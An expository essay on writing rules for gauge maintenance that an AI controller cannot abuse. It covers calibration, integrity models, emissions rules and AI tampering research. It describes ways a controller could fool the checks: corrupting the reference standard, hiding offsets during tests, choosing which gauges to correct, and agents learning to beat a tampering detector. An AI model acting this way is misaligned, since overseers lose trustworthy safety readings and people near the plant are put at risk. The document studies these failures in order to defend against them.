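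Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, defends calibration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*. Experimenters can test a new spectrometer, an instrument that separates light into its wavelengths, on hydrogen, whose spectral lines are well known. If it reproduces those lines, they have a reason to trust its readings of an unknown substance. This breaks the circle because the reason does not depend on those readings.

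Franklin argues that even the dispute over Weber ended in a reasoned judgment. The critics could detect the artificial pulses with their own method of analysis, but neither they nor Weber could detect them with Weber's method. The critics had exchanged data and programs to check each other's work, and had found no signal when they tried Weber's method on their own data. Weber had admitted that a programming error created false coincidences between two detectors, and he had reported coincidences in data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

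Franklin and Collins have each conceded something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin calls the gravitational-wave case untypical, since in most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate. The same notes quote Collins's admission that the circle was "readily broken" for one type of laser, because everyone could see whether the laser vaporised concrete. But in notes hosted by Cardiff University, Collins also maintains that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration with electrostatic pulses. Even test signals from the gravity of moving masses were open to objection, because the pull of a nearby mass is not a wave from a distant star.

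Calibration and measurement are not always as separate as in the spectrometer example. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* complicates Franklin's reply because the two are interrelated at this particle accelerator. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, accepts that every calibration relies on earlier procedures, which rely on others. In practice, scientists stop at assumptions they adopt tentatively and revise if later results conflict with them. On this view, a standard has no ultimate foundation, but its value is more than an agreement because experiments can show that it was wrong.

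A pressure gauge is much closer to the spectrometer than to Weber's detector. The piston supplies the same quantity that the gauge measures in the vessel, so there is little doubt that it is an adequate substitute for testing the gauge itself. The connection to the vessel is more doubtful, because a gauge can pass the piston test and then measure trapped gas behind a closed valve. To test the connection as well, the technician has to apply the known pressure on the vessel's side of the valve, with the valve in its working position.

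### If the controller can reach the standard

The piston gives the plant a value that did not come from the controller. The specification can then replace "the reading is true" with "the reading is within 0.08 bar of the standard's stated value at 8, 10 and 12 bar". The verifier can evaluate this condition in the world model, and a technician can test it in the plant.

The condition fails to separate the two worlds if the controller can influence the standard. Suppose the plant uses an electronic pressure source on the same network instead of a piston, and the controller makes it supply 10.6 bar at the point labelled 10.0, with the same excess at the other test points. In world 2, the sound gauge shows 10.6, and the technician concludes that it reads 0.6 too high. The controller subtracts 0.6, and the gauge passes the second test. The records are now identical to those from world 1, and the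 plant has a certificate for a gauge that hides an overpressure. A controller that can tell when a test is in progress can more easily remove the false offset for the test and restore it afterwards.

So the plant has to trust that the standard has kept its value since its own last calibration, that the controller cannot change the standard, the connection or the test record, and that the gauge behaves in use as it does under test. A traceable chain helps with the first. An outside laboratory will find the 0.6 bar error when it next calibrates the pressure source, unless someone corrects the source before it leaves the plant. The other two depend on how the plant is built and who runs the tests, and a written maintenance rule has to include them as conditions.

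## What would a rule for permitted maintenance look like written out?

A reference test is only as good as the arrangements around it, such as who holds the standard, who records the results, and what the operators assume about the pressure while the gauge is off the vessel. A specification can require these arrangements as a procedure without first defining good maintenance. Businesses have long protected their accounts with procedures like these, and a 1987 paper turned the practice into a model for computers.

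### The Clark-Wilson model

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that computer security research had concentrated on secrecy and neglected *integrity*, the protection of data against fraud and error. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) collects the findings of 38 specialists who examined Clark and Wilson's model, along with the pair's response.

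In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change trusted data only by running certified programs, and the system records which user may run which program on which data. Each program must carry out a *well-formed transaction*, which keeps the data consistent. The standard example is double-entry bookkeeping, where a clerk makes both entries or neither.

The model also requires *separation of duties*. In a purchasing department, for example, different people request the goods, issue the order, receive the delivery and authorise payment. The person who writes a program is likewise not allowed to run it.

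Finally, people must check the data periodically. In a storeroom, this means balancing the inventory records against each other and counting the items in the bins.

Clark and Wilson justify the model by induction. If the data start out valid and every program turns valid data into valid data, the data will always be valid. Repairs do not fit this argument, because a fouled gauge is already in an invalid state when the repair begins. The workshop concluded that the model may need special "correcting" programs for repairs. One of its working groups also doubted whether a series of well-formed transactions is itself well-formed. The eighteen small adjustments justify the doubt, since each passed its check but together they falsified all five gauges.

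A computer can check whether its records agree with each other, but it cannot establish alone that they agree with the outside world, because it receives the result of any count as another record. A clerk who steals ten boxes and deducts ten from the inventory leaves books that balance. Clark and Wilson's remedy is to have different people handle the boxes and the records. They conceded that this deals with the outside world only indirectly, and that activities such as counting stock are hard to describe in a formal model of a computer. The computer also cannot determine whether two user accounts belong to different people, so they extended separation of duties to registration, requiring two people to register each user.

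The workshop judged the model a useful first approximation that was neither complete nor fully consistent. Its distinction between *enforcement rules* and *certification rules* applies directly to the gauge. The computer can apply enforcement rules by itself, such as refusing a user without authorisation. Certification rules need human judgment, such as whether the duties are suitably separated. The model is designed to keep certification rules few, because certification is much harder than enforcement.

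### Repairing an odometer

A US law on car odometers shows how short a procedural rule can be. Under section 32704 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a person may service, repair or replace an odometer if it shows the same mileage afterwards as before. If that is impossible, the person must set the odometer to zero, and the owner must attach a notice to the left door frame giving the old mileage and the date of the work.

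The main test compares the odometer readings before and after a repair, without asking why the mechanic opened the dashboard. This works because a car hardly moves while it is in the workshop, so an honest repair has no reason to change the mileage. Correcting a fouled pressure gauge, however, has to change the reading. The same test would forbid the command to subtract 0.6 from the gauge's reading, whether or not the gauge was fouled.

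The test also preserves old errors. If an odometer sticks for 5,000 miles before someone repairs it, its total remains 5,000 miles too low. A separate section requires a seller who knows the reading is wrong to disclose that the actual mileage is unknown.

The fallback is more useful for the gauge. A reading of zero makes the car look new, so it is not a cautious estimate of the mileage. The notice protects the buyer by recording the old reading and showing that the new one no longer gives the total.

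Other parts of the law do depend on intent. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code forbids disconnecting, resetting or altering an odometer "intending to change the mileage", and removing the door notice is an offence only with intent to defraud. The law relies less on a notion of true mileage. An earlier version referred to "the true mileage driven", but defined this as the mileage the odometer registers within its designed tolerance. Congress dropped the phrase as unnecessary when it reorganised the law in 1994.

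### Emissions monitors out of service

Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs the instruments that measure power plants' emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued these rules in 1993 for its acid rain programme, and other emissions trading programmes have since adopted them, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). Plants in these programmes need an allowance for each unit of pollution, so low readings save them money. A plant could get a lower reading by switching off its monitor during an hour of high emissions.

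The main prohibition, in *Subpart A—General* of the government's online regulations (eCFR), bars owners from disrupting a monitor and thereby avoiding measuring emissions, except during recertification or during calibration, quality assurance or maintenance under the prescribed procedure. Whether switching off a monitor is legal therefore depends on whether the plant followed the procedure, and the clause does not mention intent.

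J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023) reproduces the procedure. Plants must log the date, time and nature of every test, adjustment and repair. They test their monitors daily with gases of known concentration, and routine adjustments must bring the readings as close as practicable to the known values. After a repair that could affect accuracy, the data do not count until the monitor passes a new test. A successful daily test validates the data for only 26 hours. A monitor that corrects its own readings must record either the uncorrected reading or the size of the correction.

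Under the eCFR, a plant that burns fuel during an hour without valid data must report a substitute value, whatever the reason for the gap. The table gives the substitute values for sulphur dioxide from the eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*.

| Share of hours with valid data | Length of the gap | Value to report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
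| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest of the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

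For an oxygen monitor used to calculate how much fuel the plant burned, the plant must instead report low values, because less leftover oxygen implies that it burned more fuel. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021) grades substitute data by how likely they are to overestimate emissions.

The values for short gaps can understate emissions. Suppose a plant with a good record normally emits 200 parts per million of sulphur dioxide. Its filter fails for 20 hours and it emits 1,000, but the monitor is out of service for those same hours, so the plant reports 200 throughout. Only the ban on disruption and the maintenance log protect the emissions record in this case. Averaging makes sense for annual totals, where small errors can cancel out. But a single overpressure can burst a vessel, so a rule for the gauge should assume the worst case from the first minute of a gap.

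### The rule in temporal logic

Suppose the vessel has five gauges, as in the voting example, and time advances in steps of one minute. The rule uses the following statements, each of which is true or false at every step. All but the last two refer to a particular gauge.

- *touch*: a person or the controller is changing some part of the gauge's installation, which includes the gauge, its port, its valve and its wiring. Work on the shared alarm counts as touching all five gauges.
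- *alter*: the same as *touch*, but leaving out the steps that connect and disconnect the reference standard for a test.
- *closed*: the valve between the gauge and the vessel is not fully open.
- *out*: the gauge carries an out-of-service mark.
- *permit*: the work follows a listed procedure, and someone who gains nothing from a "safe" verdict has signed a permit for it.
- *test*: a technician completes a comparison with the standard at 8, 10 and 12 bar and logs the results.
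- *pass*: a technician completes such a test, the gauge reads within 0.08 bar of the standard's stated value at all three pressures, and its signal reaches the alarm.
- *shut*: the plant has vented the vessel and shut it down.
- *safe*: the verdict is "safe".

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary symbols → (if … then), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not):

- G *a* means that *a* holds at every step.
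- Y *a* means that *a* held at the previous step.
- *a* S *b* means that *b* held at some step up to now, and *a* has held at every step after it.
- F≤*n* *a* means that *a* holds now or at some point in the next *n* steps.

The rule has seven clauses. To shorten one of them, let *idle* stand for *out* ∧ ¬*alter*.

| Clause | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | G (*touch* → *permit*) | All work on a gauge needs a permit. |
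| Mark | G ((*touch* ∨ *closed*) → *out*) | A gauge is out of service during any work and whenever its valve is closed. |
| Default | G (*safe* → at least 3 gauges are not *out* and read 9.9 or less) | A gauge that is out of service counts against safety. |
| As-found test | G (*alter* → Y (*out* S (*out* ∧ *test*))) | Before anyone alters a gauge, a technician tests it during the same outage. |
| Return test | G ((Y *out* ∧ ¬*out*) → Y (*idle* S (*idle* ∧ *pass*))) | A gauge returns to service only if it has passed a test in this outage and nobody has altered it since. |
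| Limit | G ((*touch* ∧ ¬*shut*) → no other gauge is *out*) | While the plant is running, people and the controller work on one gauge at a time. |
| Deadline | G (*out* → F≤480 (¬*out* ∨ *shut*)) | Within eight hours, the gauge is back or the vessel is shut down. |

The default clause uses 9.9 bar because a gauge that passes its test may still read 0.1 bar too low, 0.08 from the test's tolerance and 0.02 from the piston. A "safe" verdict requires three gauges in service to read 9.9 bar or less. If at most two gauges in service read more than 0.1 bar too low, at least one of those three is no more than 0.1 bar too low, so the pressure is at most 10.0 bar, however many gauges are out of service. Marking a gauge as out can change the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so the controller cannot use the mark to silence the alarm.

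### Running the actions through the rule

To repeat the hard case with five gauges, suppose all five read 10.3 bar and the alarm is sounding. In world 1, the pressure is 9.7 bar and fouling makes every gauge read 0.6 bar too high. In world 2, the pressure is 10.3 bar and every gauge is accurate.

The controller obtains a permit for gauge A and marks it out of service. A technician tests the gauge on the piston, and the controller then subtracts 0.6. In world 1 the gauge passes and returns to service. The alarm keeps sounding until the third gauge returns, because "safe" requires three low readings. In world 2 the adjusted gauge fails, and the controller has until the deadline to undo the adjustment, replace the gauge or shut the vessel down. The alarm sounds throughout. The rule permits the correction in world 1 and keeps the falsified gauge out of use in world 2.

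The other actions in the running example give these results:

| Action | Result | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Clean or repair a gauge under a permit | Allowed if the gauge passes afterwards | Return test |
| Replace a gauge with an untested spare | The spare stays out of service | Return test |
| Add an offset to a gauge in service | Forbidden, even if the offset would correct it | Mark |
| Close the valve of a gauge in service | Forbidden | Mark |
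| Disconnect the alarm | Forbidden unless the vessel is shut down | Limit |
| Adjust a gauge before anyone has tested it | Forbidden, because it destroys the evidence about past readings | As-found test |
| Lower five sound gauges in small steps | Stopped at the first step of 0.1 bar | Return test |
| Take a gauge apart and leave it | The plant has to shut down | Deadline |

The mark clause and the limit together forbid disconnecting the alarm while the plant is running. Disconnecting it counts as touching all five gauges, so the mark clause requires all five to be out of service, which the limit forbids during operation.

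The controller can still lower a sound gauge by up to 0.08 bar and pass the return test. It can do this to all five gauges, but only once each, because each test compares the gauge with the piston rather than with the other gauges. The default clause already allows for this error.

Part 75 requires a plant to retest a monitor after a routine adjustment made by turning a screw on it, but not after the same adjustment made in software, in the plant's data system. The controller's command to subtract 0.6 is a software adjustment, so the gauge rule has to require a test after both physical and software adjustments.

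Neglect passes all seven clauses. A controller that never touches a gauge needs no permits or tests, even if all five gauges drift. This is a mild form of vacuous satisfaction, and an expiry clause prevents it:

> G (¬*out* → P≤43,200 *pass*)

Here P≤*n* *a* means that *a* held at some point in the last *n* steps, and 43,200 minutes are 30 days. A gauge whose last successful test is older than that counts as out of service. If gauges can drift by 0.1 bar in a month, the threshold in the default clause must also fall from 9.9 to 9.8 bar. The workshop's auditing group considered business data more questionable the longer ago they were last checked. Katzke and Ruthberg record its similar proposal that checked data carry a time stamp.

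A gauge could also return for one minute and then go out for another eight hours. Part 75 discourages this by making the substitute values harsher as the share of valid hours falls. The gauge rule could bar further permits for elective work on any gauge that has been out for more than 5% of the month (36 hours in a 30-day month).

The rule is in one respect easier to check than the requirement that a gauge be sound infinitely often. Every clause refers to the past or to a fixed period ahead, so a finite log can show a violation. The controller can comply without the technicians' help, by leaving the gauges alone and shutting the vessel down in time, so the specification needs no "if the sensors work" premise that the controller could make false.

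### Abuses and repairs that the rule misjudges

A corrupted standard defeats the return test. If the controller has raised the standard's pressures by 0.6 bar, a sound gauge passes only after someone has adjusted it to read 0.6 bar too low. Working on one gauge at a time, the controller could falsify three gauges within 24 hours and silence the alarm without violating any clause. The plant could reduce the risk by using three standards, each with its own custodian: one for gauges A and B, one for C and D, and one for E. A single corrupted standard could then falsify at most two gauges, and a "safe" verdict would still be reliable.

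Someone could also leave the standard alone and enter false results. *CAPEC-536*, from MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, covers malicious data that an attacker injects during configuration or recalibration. In world 2, the attacker would record a gauge reading of 10.6 instead of 10.0 for the as-found test at 10.0 bar, then 10.0 instead of 9.4 for the return test. The computer could reject an impossible entry, but both of these are plausible. A second person who enters the same numbers from the same sheet adds little protection. The workshop considered separation stronger when two people reach a result by different methods. For example, one technician could set the piston and record its pressure while another, who does not know the setting, records the gauge's reading.

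Indirect influence is harder to exclude. Suppose all five gauges read 0.02 bar too low for every degree above the temperature at which the technician tested them. The controller can then make them all read 0.6 bar too low, without touching any of them, by running the process 30 degrees above that temperature. If *touch* covered everything that affects a reading, ordinary heating would need a permit, and the rule would make the plant unworkable, as the ban on contact did. A narrower solution is to treat a gauge as out of service whenever its temperature is outside the tested range. This works for temperature if the plant has a thermometer that the controller cannot falsify, but someone has to think of every other influence and write a separate clause for it.

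The rule also blocks some good repairs. Suppose a gauge reads too high only while a nearby compressor is running, and the controller works out a correction for only those times. If the listed procedures allow only constant corrections, nobody can sign a permit for it, however accurate it is. The plant can add a procedure to the list, but under Clark and Wilson's separation of duties, whoever writes it may not carry it out. Until then, the gauge stays uncorrected or out of service. A longer list reduces such delays, but the people who certify it have more procedures to check.

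### What the verifier can prove

The verifier can establish three things within the world model. It can go through the controller's commands and confirm that *touch* is true for each one that directly changes a gauge's installation. It can also prove that the controller's policy never violates a clause, and that the verdict is reliable if at most two gauges in service read too low by more than the allowed amount.

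For the plant itself, people still have to vouch for the standards, the test log and the gauges' behaviour in use, as with any reference test. The rule adds two points for them to certify:

- The people who sign permits gain nothing from a "safe" verdict. The verifier can check that a signature belongs to someone on the list, but not whether that person's bonus depends on production.
- The out-of-service mark responds to the valve's actual position. The technician reopens the valve after the last test, so the return test cannot confirm that it is open.

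The condition that at most two gauges read too low is also an assumption, though the tests support it. If each of the five gauges independently has a 1% chance of reading too low before its next test, the chance that three or more do so is about 1 in 100,000. That figure excludes shared causes, such as heat or a single bad standard, which can make all five read too low at once.

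## Does the purpose behind the action matter?

A controller can pass every reference test and still determine the verdict by choosing which gauges to repair. Suppose ten gauges measure the pressure in the same vessel, and the overseer relies on their average. The true pressure is 10.3 bar. Five gauges read 10.9 bar and five read 9.7, so the errors cancel, the average is correct, and the alarm sounds.

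The controller then requests a service for each of the five high gauges. Each one reads 0.6 bar too high on the piston, so the controller subtracts 0.6 and the gauge passes its second test. Nobody services the low gauges. Five gauges now read 10.3 bar and five read 9.7, so the average error has moved from 0 to −0.3 bar. The average reading is now 10.0 bar, just within the limit, and the alarm stops.

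All five corrections were accurate. An expiry date on tests would eventually catch the low gauges, but with a 30-day period the vessel could stay over its limit for weeks. Checking the accuracy of the average works sooner. Each correction lowers the average by 0.06 bar, so the second puts it more than 0.1 bar out. But that check also stops an honest technician who plans to correct the high gauges in the morning and the low ones in the afternoon. At noon the technician and the controller have done the same work and seem to differ only in their purpose.

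### The designers' purpose and the controller's

"Purpose" can mean what the designers wanted from the gauges or what the controller was trying to achieve. AI safety researchers have used both meanings to define tampering.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering in terms of the user's assumptions. It studies agents that learn to maximize the reward they get from a program, the reward function, which they may be able to influence. The user assumes, explicitly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that the program will then come to reward the intended task. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the program by making one of those conditions fail.

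In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds to a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program at first rewards rocks, and the user corrects it when the agent comes by. Stepping on certain tiles switches the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The user assumes the agent will neither avoid the user nor step on those tiles. An agent that simply maximises reward does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

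Changing a gauge would count as tampering with the reward function's *inputs*, for which Everitt and colleagues use a different test. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship between the inputs and the task-relevant features of the state outside its "intended range of variation". A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within that range, while a robot that tapes pictures of diamonds to the lens goes outside it. The test refers to task-relevant features because a camera with a picture taped to its lens still correctly shows what is in front of it. A gauge behind a closed valve is a similar case.

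Neither test works on a model of the physics alone. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from an ordinary model of states, actions and rewards whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone also has to state which part of the world is the reward function and what the user assumed about it.

The other definition depends on what the system is trying to do. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) define measurement tampering in the glossary of *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a paper mainly about test datasets. By their definition, an AI tampers when it does something bad and purposefully interferes with several measurements at once so that the result looks good. They restrict the term to measurements robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance, so they think tampering takes some "intention" (their quotation marks). The false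 offset on a single gauge in world 2 would therefore not qualify.

Three more cases show where the definitions disagree:

- In a careless repair, the controller flushes a gauge and leaves cleaning fluid in the port, so the gauge reads 0.6 bar too low.
- In a well-meant miscalibration, the controller takes its corrections from the data sheet for another model. It believes it is improving all ten gauges but makes them all read 0.6 bar too low.
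- In a sound repair that nobody foresaw, the controller corrects the gauge that reads too high only while a compressor is running.

| Case | By the designers' intent | By the controller's intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless repair | Tampering | Not tampering | Can hide an overpressure |
| Well-meant miscalibration | Tampering | Not tampering | Can hide an overpressure |
| Unforeseen sound repair | Depends on how the designers stated the range | Not tampering | Makes the readings more accurate |
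| Correcting only the high gauges to stop the alarm | Not tampering, unless the designers set a range for the average | Tampering, if accurate corrections can count as interference | Hides an overpressure |

A range stated as "within 0.1 bar of the pressure" classifies the unforeseen repair correctly, while one stated as "no corrections except constant ones" misclassifies it.

For a safety specification, ignoring carelessness is a serious fault, because an overpressure is just as dangerous when nobody meant to hide it. It is possible to judge carelessness without looking for a motive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blame separately from intention. They take the amount by which an action raises the probability of a bad outcome, compared with an alternative, and reduce it if the alternative would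 have cost more:

> blame = (increase in probability) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

Here *N* is a number above the largest possible cost, and the larger *N* is, the less a given cost reduces blame. Suppose that skipping the test after a repair leaves a 5% chance that the gauge will fail to show an overpressure, and doing the test leaves a 1% chance. If the test costs 1 unit and *N* is 10, the blame for skipping it is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036.

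An agent can be judged by probabilities other than the ones it believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, and they judge the doctor by the probabilities the warnings would have supplied. By the same standard, a controller that used the wrong data sheet is to blame for the readings, even if its intentions were good.

### Listing the intended conditions

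One reply in defense of the designers' definition is that the designers can list the conditions they have in mind. Everitt and colleagues do this in their formal model, where the intended conditions for the reward function are a subset of all state-action pairs. A verifier can then use the list without considering anyone's state of mind. The clauses of a written maintenance rule are a list of this kind.

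For the ten gauges, however, a list of pairs of states and actions does not separate the honest technician from the selective controller. Both correct a gauge that reads 0.6 bar too high while the plant is in the same state. They differ in what they will do in the afternoon. The designers could add the day's work to the state and forbid anyone to correct two high gauges in a row while a low one is waiting. That would be a simple fix for this case, but somebody would have to think of it first.

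A system under pressure to get a good result also tends to find whatever its designers left out. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports this happening in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the probability of tampering, penalised the agent according to that estimate, and ended the episode when it passed 50%.

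The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. Although the detector was trained rather than written as a list, the agent got around it in much the same way as the eighteen small adjustments got around the median check.

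A complete list might remove the need to refer to the designers' intent, or it might only record that intent. Either way, the list has to cover every way of misusing the gauges, whereas a test of the controller's own reasons might not need to.

### Intention as a reason for acting

Some definitions of intention are formal enough for a computer to apply to a model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, where an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

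Suppose there is time to service only five gauges before the shift ends, each service lowers the controller's score by 1, and a "safe" verdict raises it by 10. Servicing five high gauges gives a score of 10 − 5 = 5, and doing nothing gives 0. If the verdict were guaranteed to be "safe", doing nothing would be the better choice, with a score of 10. The controller therefore services the gauges to get the verdict.

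Another controller gains 2 units for each accurate gauge and nothing from the verdict. Servicing the high gauges also gives it 5 units. If a "safe" verdict were guaranteed, doing nothing would still give it 0, so the verdict was not its reason for servicing them.

A controller with both motives is harder to classify. Working gains it 10 from the verdict and 10 from five accurate gauges, less 5 for the effort, for a total of 15. If only the verdict were guaranteed, doing nothing would give 10, so it would still do the work. Both papers handle this by fixing several outcomes together. If both outcomes were guaranteed, doing nothing would give 20, so the controller would skip the work, which means it intended both. The definitions require the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

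The answer also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the *reference set* and let the modeler choose it. Their example is a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job with the same pay would have pleased his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her, but if the alternative is the other job, he intended only to impress her.

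For maintenance, the useful comparison is with servicing other gauges. If the controller with both motives had serviced the low gauges, the alarm would have kept sounding and the controller would have gained 10 − 5 = 5. If a "safe" verdict had been guaranteed, servicing the low gauges would have gained it 15, as much as it gained from servicing the high ones. The controller therefore picked the high gauges because of the verdict, even though it also had a legitimate reason to do maintenance.

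Ward and colleagues found a flaw in how the earlier paper gets from affecting a variable to intending a particular value of it. Consider a recommendation system that gains when a user watches, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Sleep is the best outcome for the system, so the 2018 definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, a case it cannot influence. They instead define intention for particular circumstances, and count only the circumstances in which the agent's choice made a difference. Under their definition, the first controller intends a "safe" verdict when the pressure is 10.3 bar but not when it is 9.3 bar, because the average is then already low enough.

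The improved definition still leaves out known side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have set the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Similarly, a controller whose only goal is accurate gauges may correct the high ones first, knowing that this will hide an overpressure until the next day, without intending to hide it. Ward and colleagues formalise what lawyers call *direct intent*. The law also recognises *indirect intent*, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone wants. A safety specification would need to cover at least indirect intent as well.

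### Testing for intention

The calculations so far used the controller's preferences, which may be unknown. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test in which an observer fixes the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent with the coin always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so it was not running there only to get the coin.

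The test can be ambiguous when applied to language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence may have drawn its attention to what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless.

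A verifier that has the controller's policy can run the test inside the world model. It holds the verdict at "safe", lets the policy respond to that change, and checks whether the controller still picks the high gauges. This could expose a controller that plans around the verdict. A controller with a fixed instruction to service the gauge with the highest reading first hides the overpressure just as well, but the test would not expose it, because it does the same thing whatever the verdict. Ward and colleagues prove that the test agrees with their definition only for agents that respond optimally to every such change and switch only for a strict gain.

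### Removing the incentive

Designers can also try to ensure that the controller has no incentive to bring about a particular verdict. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its reward. In a causal diagram, arrows must lead from the decision through the outcome to the reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. During training, the agent gets credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this credit, the designers score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour.

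In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state, training scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

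For the vessel, the condition of the gauges would be the delicate state. If the default is to leave them alone, training scores the controller as if the average were still 10.3 bar, so it gains nothing by servicing the high gauges. But it also gains nothing by servicing the others, and it loses 1 unit for each service, so it stops doing maintenance altogether. The plant then needs a fixed maintenance schedule, or a separate reward for gauges that pass a test on the piston.

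Over more than one time step, the designers cannot identify these path-specific effects from experiments alone, so they also need a simulation or extra assumptions. This is less of a problem for a safety proof, which already includes a world model.

A more basic difficulty is that a controller with no incentive to alter the gauges can still disturb them. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Gauges are not very stable either, since ordinary heat and vibration can make them inaccurate.

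*Decoupled approval*, the method Uesato and colleagues tested in their simulated world, breaks the link between tampering and the feedback on it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and receives approval or disapproval of the other, and it learns only from that feedback.

Suppose a good action deserves a score of 1 and tampering deserves −1, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent is about to receive. In ordinary training, tampering scores 9 and the good action scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, the extra 10 is added to both actions' scores equally often. If the agent tampers half the time, queries about tampering score −1 + 5 = 4 on average and queries about the good action score 1 + 5 = 6. The difference is still 2, as it should be, so the agent learns the good action.

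In the apple-collecting task, an ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, and the corresponding decoupled agent in 6%. The 6% rate matched that of an agent trained on feedback it could not alter, so the decoupled agent's remaining tampering may have been mostly accidental.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whatever the query, but Uesato and colleagues note that this is false for many realistic kinds of corruption. Maintenance is probably one of them. Suppose an engineer rates one proposed service while the controller carries out another. If the average already reads too low, the high gauges look worse than they are and the low gauges look better. The engineer will then overrate proposals to correct the high ones, so the corruption depends on the query.

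### Choosing whom to ask

The controller with ten gauges can also influence the verdict by selecting the evidence. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study this using the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

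Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because the child's choice of which parent to ask doesn't change the odds but may change the answer.

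Whoever services the ten gauges can rig the verdict by choosing which ones to service. Servicing the five that read high gives an average of 10.0 bar, and servicing the five that read low gives 10.6 bar.

Unriggability alone would not be enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for winning at chess, with a coin toss deciding whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Swapping an alarm's wires can have a similar effect. If the vessel is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the alarm still sounds half the time, but mostly at the wrong times.

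An agent may also avoid information that could lower its apparent score. In one experiment, both parents would have said "doctor", but the two careers counted as equally likely until the agent asked. The agent pursued the banker's money without asking, for an apparent score of 4.9. Judged by the career both parents would have named, it scored −0.1. A controller has a similar reason not to test a gauge it expects is reading too low.

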